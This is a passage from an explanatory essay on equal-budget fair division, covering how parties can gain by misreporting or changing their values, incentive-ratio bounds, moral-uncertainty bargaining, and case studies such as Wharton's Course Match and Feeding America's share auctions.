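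If budgets are adjusted, a party could again gain by becoming harder to satisfy, which equal budgets were meant to prevent. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* finds that its adjusted budgets preserve the market's resistance to lying, but that result concerns individuals, who can barely move a group's average in a large market. A whole group that changed its values together could move its average a lot. Under a rule that favours intensity, a party could instead gain by making itself benefit more.

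*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates two claims, that a single digital mind could outweigh a human and that a great many of them could do so collectively. Equal budgets treat these cases differently. A mind that benefits a thousand times as much as an ordinary one still gets one budget, but a thousand ordinary minds get a thousand budgets if each counts as a party. They would receive 99.9% of the total against a single person. So a side that can copy itself may not need to change its values to get a larger share, and the designer has to decide who counts as a party.

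### Moral theories with budgets

The same dispute can arise within one person. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between a moral theory that tells her to pay for deworming pills for children abroad and one that tells her to support local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that if she thinks the first theory is 60% likely to be true, she should spend 60% of the money as it recommends and 40% as the other does.

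The most popular rival method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by how strongly each theory supports it and averaging the scores, weighted by Jane's credences. Suppose a dollar for deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens on the first theory, and the reverse on the second. Jane should then give everything to deworming. But if all the second theory's numbers were multiplied by more than one and a half, she should give everything to the soup kitchens. A theory that assigns large enough stakes can therefore determine where the whole fortune goes, even if Jane thinks it is probably false.

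Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a "moral marketplace" instead. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the money proportional to Jane's credence in that theory and may spend it or trade with the other representatives. An earlier working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, developed a similar idea, in which each theory determines how its share is used.

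If the representatives can gain from a deal, Nash's rule picks the deal, with proportional spending as the disagreement point. In one case, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If each representative spent its half on its favourite charity, one on fertility treatment and the other on contraception, the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on those.

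Multiplying one theory's numbers by ten doesn't change the deal, just as it wouldn't change a party's budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as a strength. In their example, a religion that Jane hardly believes in claims that a donation will save a soul from eternal damnation. Under expected choiceworthiness, stakes that high can decide where all the money goes, whereas in the marketplace the religion controls only its tiny share.

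The drawback is the same as for the digital minds, because a theory may be right that a great deal is at stake. Trade can partly make up for this. Kaczmarek and colleagues think it seems appropriate, when a person faces several choices, to give a theory more say in the ones that matter most according to that theory. A theory could then give up influence over minor decisions in return for influence over major ones. As with goods, this takes account of how one choice compares with another for the same theory, but not of how one theory's stakes compare with another's.

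Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use Nash's rule with credences as exponents. An exponent in Nash's product acts like a budget, as it did for the risk-averse A, so a theory with 60% of the credence has 60% of the bargaining power however large its numbers are. Splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't help it either, because Jane must divide her credence between them, and their exponents add up to the old one. A thousand copies of a digital mind would get a thousand budgets only if nobody divided the original's budget among them.

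Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut. They also see a tension between avoiding comparisons between theories and taking account of how much is at stake according to each theory.

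## How much can a party still gain by moving prices?

Although a party can't enlarge an equal budget by changing its values, it can still shift prices in its favour.

Suppose A and B each have 100 tokens to spend on 100 near galaxies and 100 far ones. A values only the near ones, while B values all 200 equally. If both are honest, every galaxy costs one token, A buys the near ones and B buys the far ones. A then gets 100% of what it values and B gets 50%.

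Now suppose B's values change so that it values a far galaxy at a hundredth of a near one. A still doesn't want the far galaxies, so their price falls until B will take them. B pays two tokens for all of them and spends its other 98 on near galaxies, competing with A. B gets 49.5 near galaxies and all the far ones, which is 75% of what it originally wanted. A is left with 50.5 near galaxies.

To derive the prices, let v be the value B puts on a far galaxy, counting a near one as 1, and let p be the price of a near galaxy. B buys some of each kind, which it would do only if both gave it the same value per token, so a far galaxy must cost vp. The parties spend all 200 tokens, so 100p + 100vp = 200, which gives

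p = 2/(1 + v).

A's 100 tokens therefore buy 50(1 + v) near galaxies, and B gets the other 50(1 − v) along with all the far ones.

| Value B puts on a far galaxy | Price of a near galaxy | Price of a far galaxy | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction, old standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 55% | 72.5% |
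| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 50.5% | 74.75% |

B's satisfaction is 50% in every row by its new standard, so an observer who judged B only by its present values would see no gain. An honest B spends 100 tokens on galaxies that nobody else wants, while the changed B gets the same galaxies for two tokens.

### When both parties want some of everything

Price effects are usually smaller when rivals compete for every good. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of land and 100 of water, again with 100 tokens each. A's utility from L units of land and W of water is L^0.9 × W^0.1, and B's is L^0.5 × W^0.5. With these utilities, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, a party always spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each good, equal to that good's exponent. A spends 90 tokens on land and 10 on water, and B spends 50 on each, so all the land costs 140 tokens and all the water costs 60. A gets 64.3 units of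 land and 16.7 of water.

If A claims an exponent of a for land, it gets a fraction a/(a + 0.5) of the land and (1 − a)/(1.5 − a) of the water. Its best claim maximises

0.9 ln[a/(a + 0.5)] + 0.1 ln[(1 − a)/(1.5 − a)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives 8a² − 23a + 13.5 = 0, so a is about 0.82. By understating its taste for land, A makes land cheaper and water more expensive. A benefits because it buys most of the land and little of the water. It ends up with 62.2 units of land and 26.3 of water. Its true utility rises by 1.6%, while B's utility falls by 3.2%.

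The gain is small because B spends 50 tokens on each good whatever A does. If nobody else wants one of the goods, the gain can be much larger, even with Cobb–Douglas utilities. Suppose A wants only near galaxies, and B's exponents are 0.3 for near ones and 0.7 for far ones. If B reports these honestly, it gets 23% of the near galaxies and all the far ones. If B instead claims exponents of 0.99 and 0.01, it gets almost half of the near galaxies and still all the far ones. B's true utility rises by 26%, while A's share of the near galaxies falls from 77% to 50%.

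### Limits on the gain

The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a party can multiply its true utility by misreporting while everyone else's claims stay fixed. Chen, Deng and Zhang introduced the measure for Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed stock of goods, in *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market?* An equal-budget equilibrium is the equilibrium of a Fisher market in which all budgets are the same.

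Chen, Deng and colleagues later proved in *Incentive ratio* (2022) that no party can more than double its utility if the goods are substitutes, meaning that when the prices of some goods rise, nobody buys less of the others. This result covers linear utilities like those in the galaxy example.

The proof compares the liar's new bundle with what it could have bought at the honest prices. It deals separately with two groups of goods:

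- Some goods cost at least as much after the lie as before. The liar can't have spent more than its budget on them, so at the old prices they would have cost no more than one budget.
- The other goods became cheaper, and because the goods are substitutes, the other parties now spend at least as much on them as before. So the liar's own spending on them must have fallen by at least the total drop in their prices. Even at the old prices, the liar's new bundle of these goods would cost no more than it spent on them when it was honest, which again is at most one budget.

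At the honest prices, the new bundle would have cost at most two budgets. The liar could therefore have bought half of it by being honest, and with a concave utility, half a bundle is worth at least half as much as the whole. So the new bundle is worth at most twice what the liar would have got by being honest. In the galaxy example, B's 100 far galaxies and 49.5 near ones would have cost 149.5 tokens at the honest prices.

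Chen and colleagues proved a smaller maximum ratio for utilities that also scale up regularly with the size of the bundle, as linear and Cobb–Douglas utilities do. A party's ratio is then at most 2 minus its share of the total budget. For two parties with equal budgets, the maximum is 1.5. The ratio in the galaxy example gets arbitrarily close to 1.5 as v shrinks, so this limit is tight.

For n equal budgets the limit is 2 − 1/n, and a larger version of the example shows that this is tight too. Nine parties want only near galaxies, B values all galaxies equally, and there are 900 near galaxies and 100 far ones. If everyone is honest, each party gets 100 galaxies that it values. If B comes to care almost only for near galaxies, it gets the 100 far ones for almost nothing and about 90 near ones as well. B gains 90%, and each of the other nine loses 10%.

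With Cobb–Douglas utilities, a party can multiply its utility by at most e^(1/e), about 1.445, by misstating its preferences. To get r times as much of a good, it must claim an exponent at least r times its true one, because its extra spending also raises the price. Exponents add up to 1, so the true one can be at most 1/r. Getting r times as much of that good therefore multiplies the party's utility by at most r^(1/r), which is largest when r equals e, about 2.718. Chen and colleagues come close to this limit with an example in which one party's budget is tiny compared with its rival's. That party's true exponent is 1/e on the good that both want, with the rest on a good that the rival hardly wants, but it claims to want almost only the first.

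Leontief utilities describe goods useful only in fixed proportions, as when a computing job needs a fixed amount of memory for each hour of processor time. These goods are not substitutes, but the ratio is still below 2, and examples come arbitrarily close to 2. The best lie makes only the good that the rival needs most scarce, so that the rival's budget buys as little as possible and the liar gets everything else. If every party needs the same good most, no party can gain by lying.

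Chen and colleagues also ran simulations to see how typical such cases are. They drew tastes and budgets at random for markets with 10, 20 or 30 parties and between 10 and 100 goods, and tried 1,000 random misreports in each of 100 markets of each size. No misreport raised the liar's utility by more than 15%, and sometimes none helped. This suggests that near-doubling is rare, but a skilled liar might gain more than 15%, because random guesses will often miss the best lie.

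However, no fixed limit on the gain holds for every concave utility. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a party with 1% of the money values two goods equally. Its rival desperately wants almost all of the second good, and beyond that values the two goods equally. If the small party claims to care almost only about the second good, the price of that good rises until the rival spends all its money on it. The small party then gets all of the first good, and its utility rises from 1% of its maximum to at least 50%.

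Equal budgets put a rough limit on how much a party can gain by moving prices. With n parties, an honest one can always afford 1/n of everything, which is worth at least 1/n of its maximum utility if its utility is concave. So moving prices can't multiply its utility by more than n, or by more than two when there are two parties. If parties start with particular goods instead of equal budgets of money, there may be no limit.

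### Newer results

Sometimes land isn't sorted into kinds beforehand, and the auctioneer draws the boundaries according to what the parties report. A party can then also lie about where the better land begins. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows that the equal-budget rule still has an incentive ratio of 2 here. It also gives an envy-free rule for two parties with a ratio of 4/3.

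In *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) study groups that coordinate their lies. In a group of c parties with linear utilities, one member can multiply its utility by up to c + 1 without any other member losing. But no group, whatever its size, can more than double every member's utility. Under two other well-known rules, one in which parties take turns picking goods and one in which they "eat" their favourites at equal speed, every member of a group can multiply its utility by a factor approaching c + 1.

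The limit of 2 also holds in some settings without private bundles. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) studied voters who split a public budget between shared projects. Nash's rule has an incentive ratio of 2 in this setting if the voters' utilities are concave. When voters only approve or disapprove of projects, no rule that meets a demanding fairness condition satisfied by Nash's rule can have a lower ratio. Three other rules they studied have ratios that grow in proportion to the number of voters or projects. In experiments, some voter could gain by manipulating Nash's rule in almost every case, but the gains were small.

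The only feature of public spending their proof uses is that any two outcomes can be averaged, and divisions of goods into private bundles can be averaged too. If the proof carries over, the limit of 2 would hold under Nash's rule even where it fails under equal budgets, as in the example of the desperate rival. But the outcome under Nash's rule depends on each party's attitude to risk, so a party would again gain by becoming less cautious.

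### What the limits leave out

An incentive ratio measures the liar's gain, but the victim's loss may be much larger. In an example from Chen and colleagues, translated here into computing, A has two thirds of the money and B has one third. A needs two units of processor time for each unit of memory, and B needs the reverse. By exaggerating its need for memory, A raises its own utility by 25% and halves B's. Part of B's loss is waste, because A ends up with two thirds of the memory, including a quarter of the total supply that it cannot use.

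Several liars can do even more damage while gaining little. In a reversed version of the ten-party example, there are 100 near galaxies and 900 far ones. One party wants only near galaxies, and the other nine value all galaxies equally. If everyone is honest, each party gets 100 galaxies that it values. If all nine come to care almost only for near galaxies, each of them gets about ten near ones, plus 100 far ones for almost nothing. Each of the nine gains 10%, while the tenth party loses 90%. If only one of the nine tried this, it could gain about 0.3%.

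The tenth party can't lose more than 90% because its budget can always buy a tenth of the near galaxies, which is what an even split would give it. In the two-party example, A also loses almost everything it had gained by trading instead of taking an even split.

Incentive ratios also hold everyone else's claims fixed. In the two-party galaxy example, this makes little difference, because A can't gain by changing its own claims in response to B's. Whatever A claims, B can buy half of everything, so B gets at least half of the total value it claims. If B claims that a far galaxy is worth a hundredth of a near one, the far galaxies supply only a small part of that half, and the rest must come from near ones. That leaves A with at most 50.5 near galaxies, which it already gets by being honest.

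Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, studied markets in which everyone may lie. His parties start with goods instead of tokens, but equal budgets are equivalent to starting with half of everything and trading. He reports a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz for two parties and two goods. An outcome can be an equilibrium of the lying game exactly when, at some price, each party trades in the same direction as it would if honest, and no more than it would if honest. On a diagram, these outcomes form a lens. Thomson proposed judging how open a rule is to manipulation by the size of its set of equilibrium outcomes.

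In the land and water example, both honest trade and the outcome in which only A lies are in this lens. No trade is also an equilibrium, because if B claims not to want any trade, A can't gain by offering one. Each would then keep 50 units of land and 50 of water, leaving A 11% worse off than under honest trade and B 8% worse off. So when both parties manipulate, they may trade too little, which leaves both worse off.

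*Nash equilibria in Fisher market* (2010) is an early study of the lying game with linear utilities. According to Chen, Deng and Zhang's summary, the parties in its equilibria have no conflict over how to break ties. For example, B could falsely claim to want only near galaxies, as A truly does. They would split the near galaxies equally, A would let B have the far ones, and B would end up with 75%.

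How bad such equilibria can be depends on how the goods combine. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) compares the worst equilibrium with the honest outcome by the geometric mean of the parties' utilities. For linear utilities, lying can reduce this mean by at most a factor of 2, and the paper gives a case where the factor is about 1.44. In the galaxy example, the mean falls from 71% to 61%. For Leontief utilities, the worst factor grows in proportion to the number of parties. In every equilibrium, though, each party still does at least as well as if it received a fraction of every good equal to its share of the total budget. With equal budgets, that is an even split.

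They also studied a simpler market called the trading post, where each party puts its tokens directly on the goods it wants and each good is shared in proportion to the tokens placed on it. A party can affect the price of a good only by spending on it, so the worst equilibrium is within a factor of 2 of the best outcome for all concave utilities, and close to the best outcome for Leontief ones. But the trading post doesn't help A. B can put one token on the far galaxies and 99 on the near ones, which gives it all of the far galaxies and almost half of the near ones. B doesn't need to lie about its values or change them to do this, because nobody asks what they are.

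### Lying and really changing

If the auctioneer can inspect the parties' values, B must actually change its values to get the same prices. The same limits apply as for lying, but B is left with its new values after the division.

Suppose B has really come to value a far galaxy at a hundredth of a near one. After the division, it holds 49.5 near galaxies and 100 far ones. A third party offers it two near galaxies for all the far ones. By B's new values, the far ones are together worth only one near galaxy, so it accepts. It now has only 51.5 near galaxies, which is 26% of what it originally wanted, compared with the 50% it would have had if it had kept its original values. If B had only lied about its values, it would have refused the offer.

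A milder change is less dangerous but still risky. If B came to value a far galaxy at half a near one, the division would give it 62.5% by its old values. But it would then be willing to sell all its far galaxies for anything over 50 near ones, which could leave it with as little as 37.5% by those same values. A ban on resale would prevent this, though B might still neglect the far galaxies if using them took much effort.

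Even without a bad sale, a party can lose more than it gains by permanently changing its values. In the land and water example, A gained 1.6% by acting as though its exponent for land were 0.82 instead of 0.9. If A's exponent really changed, A would go on spending too little on land in other markets. In markets where A is too small to affect prices, its purchases would be worth 2.4% less by its original values. If A spends as much money in those markets as in the original division, the change is a net loss.

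B can also misjudge its rival. Suppose A values a far galaxy at half a near one. B's best move is to value far galaxies at slightly more than half, which brings it 62.5% by its old values. If B instead values them at a hundredth, it values them less than A does, so A takes all of them along with 25 near ones. B gets 75 near galaxies, or 37.5% by its old values, which is less than it would have had by being honest. If B was only lying about its values, it can report differently next time, but if it really changed them, it keeps the mistaken values and may see no reason, by those values, to change back.

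### What it costs to remove the gain

A strategyproof rule would remove the temptation. Richard Cole and his co-authors proposed one in 2013, the Partial Allocation mechanism. It computes the equal-budget division, then lets each party keep only a fraction of its bundle. That fraction is the product of the other parties' utilities in the division, divided by what the product would have been without that party. The more a party's presence harms the others, the more of its bundle it gives up, and nobody receives the part given up.

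In the galaxy example, an honest B keeps all its far galaxies, because A gets every near galaxy whether B is there or not. A's presence halves B's utility, so A keeps only half its near galaxies, and the other 50 go to nobody. If B changes its values so that a far galaxy is worth a hundredth of a near one, B's presence nearly halves A's utility. B then gets a larger bundle but keeps only 50.5% of it. Its satisfaction, measured by its original values, is 38%, so B does better not to change its values.

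A ends up with 50%, about the same as when B manipulates the ordinary equal-budget rule, but here B gets nothing from A's loss.

When goods are sorted into kinds, the mechanism guarantees each party at least 1/e, or 37%, of the utility it would have with equal budgets and honest reporting. Bei and colleagues describe a family of rules between the two extremes. One with an incentive ratio of 1.41, for instance, can guarantee each party 61% of that utility. They also proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee every party more than half of its equal-budget utility without using randomness.

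## Does the power over prices disappear when there are many parties?

The Partial Allocation mechanism prevents manipulation by discarding part of the resources. A designer could avoid that waste if the gain from moving prices became negligible with enough parties.

When everything sells, the price of a good is the money spent on it divided by the number of units. If a party that supplies 1% of that money withdraws, the price falls by at most 1%, provided the others keep spending the same amount. If they respond to the lower price by spending more, it falls even less. A party's power over a price therefore depends on its share of the spending on that good. One party among a thousand has only 0.1% of all the tokens, but it may be the only buyer of a particular good.

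### Copying a small market

In the land and water market, the gain from lying can shrink quickly as parties are added. A's true exponent for land is 0.9 and B's is 0.5. With one A and one B, A's best lie raises its utility by 1.6%. A larger market has k As and k Bs, with 100 units of land and 100 of water for each pair and 100 tokens for each party. If everyone is honest, prices and bundles are the same for every k.

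Suppose one A claims an exponent of a while everyone else stays honest. Counted in budgets, total spending on land is 1.4k − 0.9 + a, and this A supplies a of it. It therefore gets a fraction a/(1.4k − 0.9 + a) of the land and, by the same reasoning, (1 − a)/(0.6k + 0.9 − a) of the water. Maximising its true utility gives these results:

| Number of parties | A's best claim (true value 0.9) | A's gain |
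| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.822 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.873 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.043% |
| 20 | 0.896 | 0.010% |
| 200 | 0.8996 | 0.0001% |

The gain from lying falls roughly with the square of the number of parties. This is because, with ten times as many parties, one A's claim moves prices about a tenth as far, and the best lie is also about a tenth as large.

The loss from really changing values shrinks too. With 20 parties, A would gain 0.010% in this market if its exponent became 0.896. It would lose about 0.011% if it spent the same amount in other markets, where it is too small to affect prices.

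### What the theorems require

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved a general result of this kind. Their parties, like Thomson's, start with goods instead of tokens. An honest statement of demand is generally not a party's best reply to the others, they found. But the most that one party can gain from a better reply goes to zero as the number of parties grows, if the growth meets either of two conditions:

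- The market grows by replication, which means adding exact copies of the parties and goods already there.
- The growing markets approach a limit at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous. This correspondence lists, for each possible market, all the prices at which everything would sell. Continuity means that a slight change in the market changes the list only slightly.

The ten-party galaxy market shows why some condition is necessary. Nine parties wanted only near galaxies, and B, the only party that wanted the far ones, could gain 90%. Suppose more and more parties join who want only near galaxies, each bringing another 100 of them. B's share of the tokens goes to zero, but its possible gain rises towards 100% because it remains the only buyer of the far galaxies. In the limit, the far galaxies are a vanishing part of the total and nobody else wants them, so almost any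 price for them would clear the market, and B's claim determines which price is chosen. Copying the whole market would remove this power, because the other Bs would bid for the far galaxies whenever they became cheap.

*Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* credits Hammond (1979), Champsaur and Laroque (1982) and Jackson (1992) with extending the result to large exchange economies. In *Strategic Equilibrium in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, Herves Beloso and Moreno García (1994) proved that strategic parties end up with the same outcomes as honest ones when there are infinitely many parties, each of negligible size. They also stressed that this fails for any finite number of parties.

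Having many parties helps less if everyone in a finite market may lie at once. According to Safra's *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games* (1983), Thomson showed that adding copies of the parties to a market with two parties and two goods does not shrink the set of equilibrium outcomes. For example, the outcome in which nobody trades remains an equilibrium however many copies are added. Safra proved that a large enough market also has an equilibrium of the lying game very close to the honest outcome. So a large market can settle near the honest outcome, but its size doesn't guarantee that it will.

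Azevedo and Budish turned the idea into a standard for judging rules, called "strategy-proofness in the large". It is weaker than ordinary strategyproofness because it treats the others' reports as random draws and requires only that the expected gain from lying shrink to zero as the number of parties grows.

Freedom from envy is enough to meet this condition. Suppose a party pretends to have someone else's tastes. If many others really have those tastes, one more report barely changes the outcome, so the liar gets about what those others get. In an envy-free division, the liar would like the bundle it gets by reporting honestly at least as much as theirs, so lying gains it almost nothing. The argument holds only if there are many parties of every kind that a liar might imitate.

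### Course seats at Wharton

Business schools have tried equal budgets on a large scale to allocate seats in popular courses. Unlike land or galaxies, seats can't be divided, so if two students with identical tastes and budgets both want the last seat in a course, either both can buy it or neither can. In 2011 Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed a solution called the approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It gives students slightly different budgets at random and allows small mismatches between seats and students.

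In *Course Match*, Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe a working version they built for the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, which has about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. Students report how much they like each course, and a computer finds the prices by solving billions of small optimisation problems.

The case that students should be honest depends on the size of the market. A student's budget is random and prices depend on everyone's preferences, so a single student can't affect either by much. But the group that matters for any one course is smaller than all 1,700 students. In a course with 40 seats, each successful buyer supplies about a fortieth of the money spent on it.

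The prices the computer finds may also leave some courses over their limits. Course Match therefore raises prices until none are, then gives students, one after another, extra tokens to fill the empty seats. Nobody has shown that this last stage is strategyproof, even in the large.

The evidence from Wharton is data from two semesters of full use and surveys taken before and after the change. Students reported large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness compared with the old system, in which they bid artificial money in auctions. This is good evidence that the system works and that students like it, but it is little help in detecting manipulation, because the designers saw the preferences students reported and nobody had an independent record of their true ones. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) reports that several other business schools have since replaced course bidding with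 the same kind of mechanism.

### A search for profitable lies

A direct test is to take a real set of reports, change one student's, run the allocation again and see whether that student does better. For years this was impractical because computing a single allocation took a fleet of servers about a day. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that computes an allocation on a laptop in under an hour, and uses it to search for false reports that benefit the student who makes them.

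Budish and colleagues had data from three business schools, one with about 150 students and two with about 500, each offering about 50 classes. They treated the students' reports as their true preferences. For each student, a search program raised or lowered the stated value of one course at a time, by factors from 2 to 16,000, and kept any change that improved the student's schedule on average. Because each trial used only five random draws, they retested the promising lies at least 100 times and then 100 times more, keeping those whose gains were still statistically significant. As a check on the method, they ran the same search on Harvard Business School's draft, in which students take turns picking courses. Earlier research had shown that students can manipulate that draft.

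Unlike Wharton's program, their new one adjusts the students' random budgets. These start within about 2% of each other, and the program moves each one up or down by up to a further 1% so that every seat is filled exactly. They tested three versions of this step. In the first, the program could adjust budgets freely. In the second, it first ranked students at random and could not leave anyone envying a student of lower rank. The third used a stricter definition of envy, described below.

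The table gives the number of students for whom the search found a profitable lie, with their average gain in brackets. Here the liar knows everyone else's preferences but not the random budgets.

| School | Free adjustment | Ordinary envy limit | Strict envy limit | Harvard draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 150 students | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| About 500 students, Ivy League | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
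| About 500 students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |

At the Ivy League school, two courses were so popular that their prices exceeded some students' budgets. Budish and colleagues noticed this but were not sure why only that school had many profitable lies. They put the share of students who could gain by lying at about 7%, though 21 out of about 500 is closer to 4%. When students knew only the general mix of tastes at the school, 20 could still gain by lying under free adjustment, by 7.4% on average, and none could under the strict limit.

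The lies worked mainly by changing the liar's budget. Suppose Alice and Bob both want only the last seat in a popular course. Bob falsely lists a second choice, a cheap course that other students have already filled. If he missed the popular course, he would take the cheap one and overfill it. The program avoids this by adjusting the budgets so that Bob can outbid Alice. The budgets were supposed to ignore preferences, but they depended on them slightly, which was enough to decide who got the seat.

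The ordinary envy limit allowed a different trick. Suppose Alice also wants to do independent research, which is free and has no limit on places. She likes it even more than the popular course. If she gets only the research, she doesn't envy Bob, who gets only the popular course, so the program can give it to him. If she pretends to care less about the research, she appears to envy Bob, and the limit protects her whenever her rank is higher than his. She gets the research either way. The strict limit prevents this because it counts Alice as envying Bob if she would prefer his courses together with whatever is free.

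Budish and colleagues report that they failed to predict this manipulation in over a year of work and learned of it from the search. This is a reason to be wary of informal arguments that a system is too complicated for anyone to cheat. The large-market theorem also gives little reassurance at this scale. A student choosing five courses out of 50 has over two million possible schedules, and each full ranking of them counts as a different "kind" of student, so no school has enough students to represent every kind.

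The search is good evidence that, under the strict version, a student acting alone rarely benefits from a simple lie. Students might still find more complicated lies that work, and three schools is a small sample. The search could not test the original design, which has random budgets and no adjustment, because computing it was too slow. Budish and his co-author Abraham Othman disclose that they are founding directors of the company that sells the software. Most importantly for larger questions, the experiment tested only students acting alone.

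### Food banks and budgets set by need

Feeding America, a network of over 200 food banks in the United States, also uses artificial money. Until 2005, food banks waited their turn for donated food. Since then they have bid for truckloads in a currency called shares, and the system moves about 300 million pounds of food a year. As described by the economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, each food bank receives shares according to the need in its area, measured mainly by the number of poor people. Sealed-bid auctions take place twice a day, and the winner pays what it bid. Each night the system redistributes the spent shares in proportion to need.

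This design partly answers the objection that equal budgets ignore need. A food bank in an area with twice as many poor people gets a larger budget, but a food bank that comes to prefer cereal to vegetables does not. This works only if outsiders can measure need. The number of poor people in a county is easier to check than how much a party would benefit from a galaxy.

The auctions provide less evidence about manipulation than the course experiments do. Food banks never report their preferences, so their bids can't be compared with honest reports. Since the winner pays its own bid, every bidder has a reason to offer less than a truckload is worth to it, and the records don't show how much of this underbidding is an attempt to influence prices. With over 200 bidders, most are small relative to the whole market, but only a few may want a particular truckload on a particular day.

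### When members act together

The price-taking argument fails when there are few traders, as the economist Weretka points out. It can also fail when there are many, if they act as a bloc. Suppose the galaxy market contains many copies of A, which wants only near galaxies, and of B, which values near and far galaxies equally. There are 100 near galaxies and 100 far ones for each pair of A and B. A fraction f of the Bs agree to change their values together, while the other Bs and all the As keep theirs.

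Let each member of the bloc spend a fraction y of its 100 tokens on near galaxies. A near galaxy then costs 1 + fy tokens and a far one costs 1 − fy. By its original values, a member gets

y/(1 + fy) + (1 − y)/(1 − fy)

times what it would have got without the change. To maximise this, the members should come to value a far galaxy at v = √(1 − f), counting a near one as 1. Each member's utility is then (3 + v)/(2(1 + v)) times its original level.

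| Share of the Bs in the bloc | Gain for a member | Gain for a B outside the bloc | Loss for each A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 21% | 15% |
| 90% | 26% | 108% | 34% |
| 100% | 50% | – | 50% |

The formula does not depend on the number of copies, so fifty Bs among a hundred parties can gain as much by changing their values together as a single B can gain alone when there are only two parties.

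Suppose that eight billion people each received an equal budget to spend on the galaxies of the long-term future, and that half had A's tastes and half had B's. One B acting alone could gain at most about three billionths of one per cent. If all four billion Bs changed their values together, each would gain 50%, exactly as in a market with two people. Half of them, acting together, would gain 8.6% each. If the budgets went to value systems instead of people, and there were only two of each kind, each B could gain 8.6% alone.

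A bloc with a small fraction f of the Bs gains about f/8, so a bloc one tenth the size gains about one tenth as much, compared with one hundredth in the land and water market. This is because near and far galaxies are perfect substitutes for a B, so it loses very little at first by buying more of one kind than it would have chosen honestly.

However, as the table shows, a B outside the bloc gains more than a member does, because the bloc's change makes far galaxies cheaper for everyone who still wants them. When the bloc contains 90% of the Bs, a member gains 26%, while an outsider's utility more than doubles. So every B would like the others to form the bloc without it. If the members are only lying about their values, each is tempted, like a member of a cartel, to drop out and report honestly.

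If the members really change their values, this temptation disappears, because a member that has come to care little for far galaxies no longer wants to buy them. The bloc then needs no contract or policing. A change that reaches all members at once, through a common doctrine or a shared upbringing, would therefore threaten the division more than an agreement among them to lie about what they value. The members still face the same risk as a single party that changes its values, because they would then sell their far galaxies too cheaply.

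Something similar happens with goods instead of values. Herves Beloso and Moreno García mention growers who destroy part of their crop to raise its price, as with coffee in Brazil and cherries in Spain's Jerte Valley. In their model, which has infinitely many parties, no single grower could profit from this, but the practice makes sense for a region whose growers act together.

An A can always afford its even split, however large the bloc is, so no bloc can make it lose more than the 50% in the last row of the table.

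A designer might try to break up the blocs by making all parties with the same values split one budget. But the size of a party's share would then depend on preferences again. If a thousand Bs split one budget, each could get a full budget by changing its values to differ slightly from the others'. A party could also shrink its rivals' shares by persuading them to agree with each other. The designer would also have to decide how similar two sets of values must be to count as the same.

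## Can shares be fixed as of a date before anyone could change its values?

Under equal budgets, a party or bloc can gain by changing its values because prices depend on the parties' values at the time of the division. A designer could instead fix any of three things as of a baseline date, before anyone had a reason to change their values. The first is the preferences used in the bargain, so that each party always bargains as though it still wanted what it wanted on that date. The second is the ownership of particular resources, which the parties may then trade. The third is the size of each share alone, such as a budget or a quota, with the parties' present values determining what goes into it.

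### Bargaining with the original values

Tom Shlomi proposed in the comments on Udell's post that one should bargain with a changed agent by its original values. He also argued that a cleverer bargaining rule would not be enough, citing a theorem about rules under which nobody can gain by lying. Every such rule is equivalent to a lottery over methods that let one party choose its favourite outcome and methods that allow only two possible outcomes. The theorem applies when parties may have any preferences over the outcomes, so it does not cover the Partial Allocation mechanism, which relies on narrower assumptions, including that each party cares only about its own bundle. Parties can therefore exploit most rules that anyone would want to use, unless the rules use preferences from before the parties had a reason to change them.

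Suppose A and B divide a single good by Nash's rule, and on the baseline date A's utility exponent is 0.5 and B's is 1. A gets a third. If A later becomes risk-neutral, Nash's rule would normally give it half, but if the rule uses the exponents from the baseline date, A still gets a third. Building a greedier successor doesn't help either, since the successor gets only what its creator would have got.

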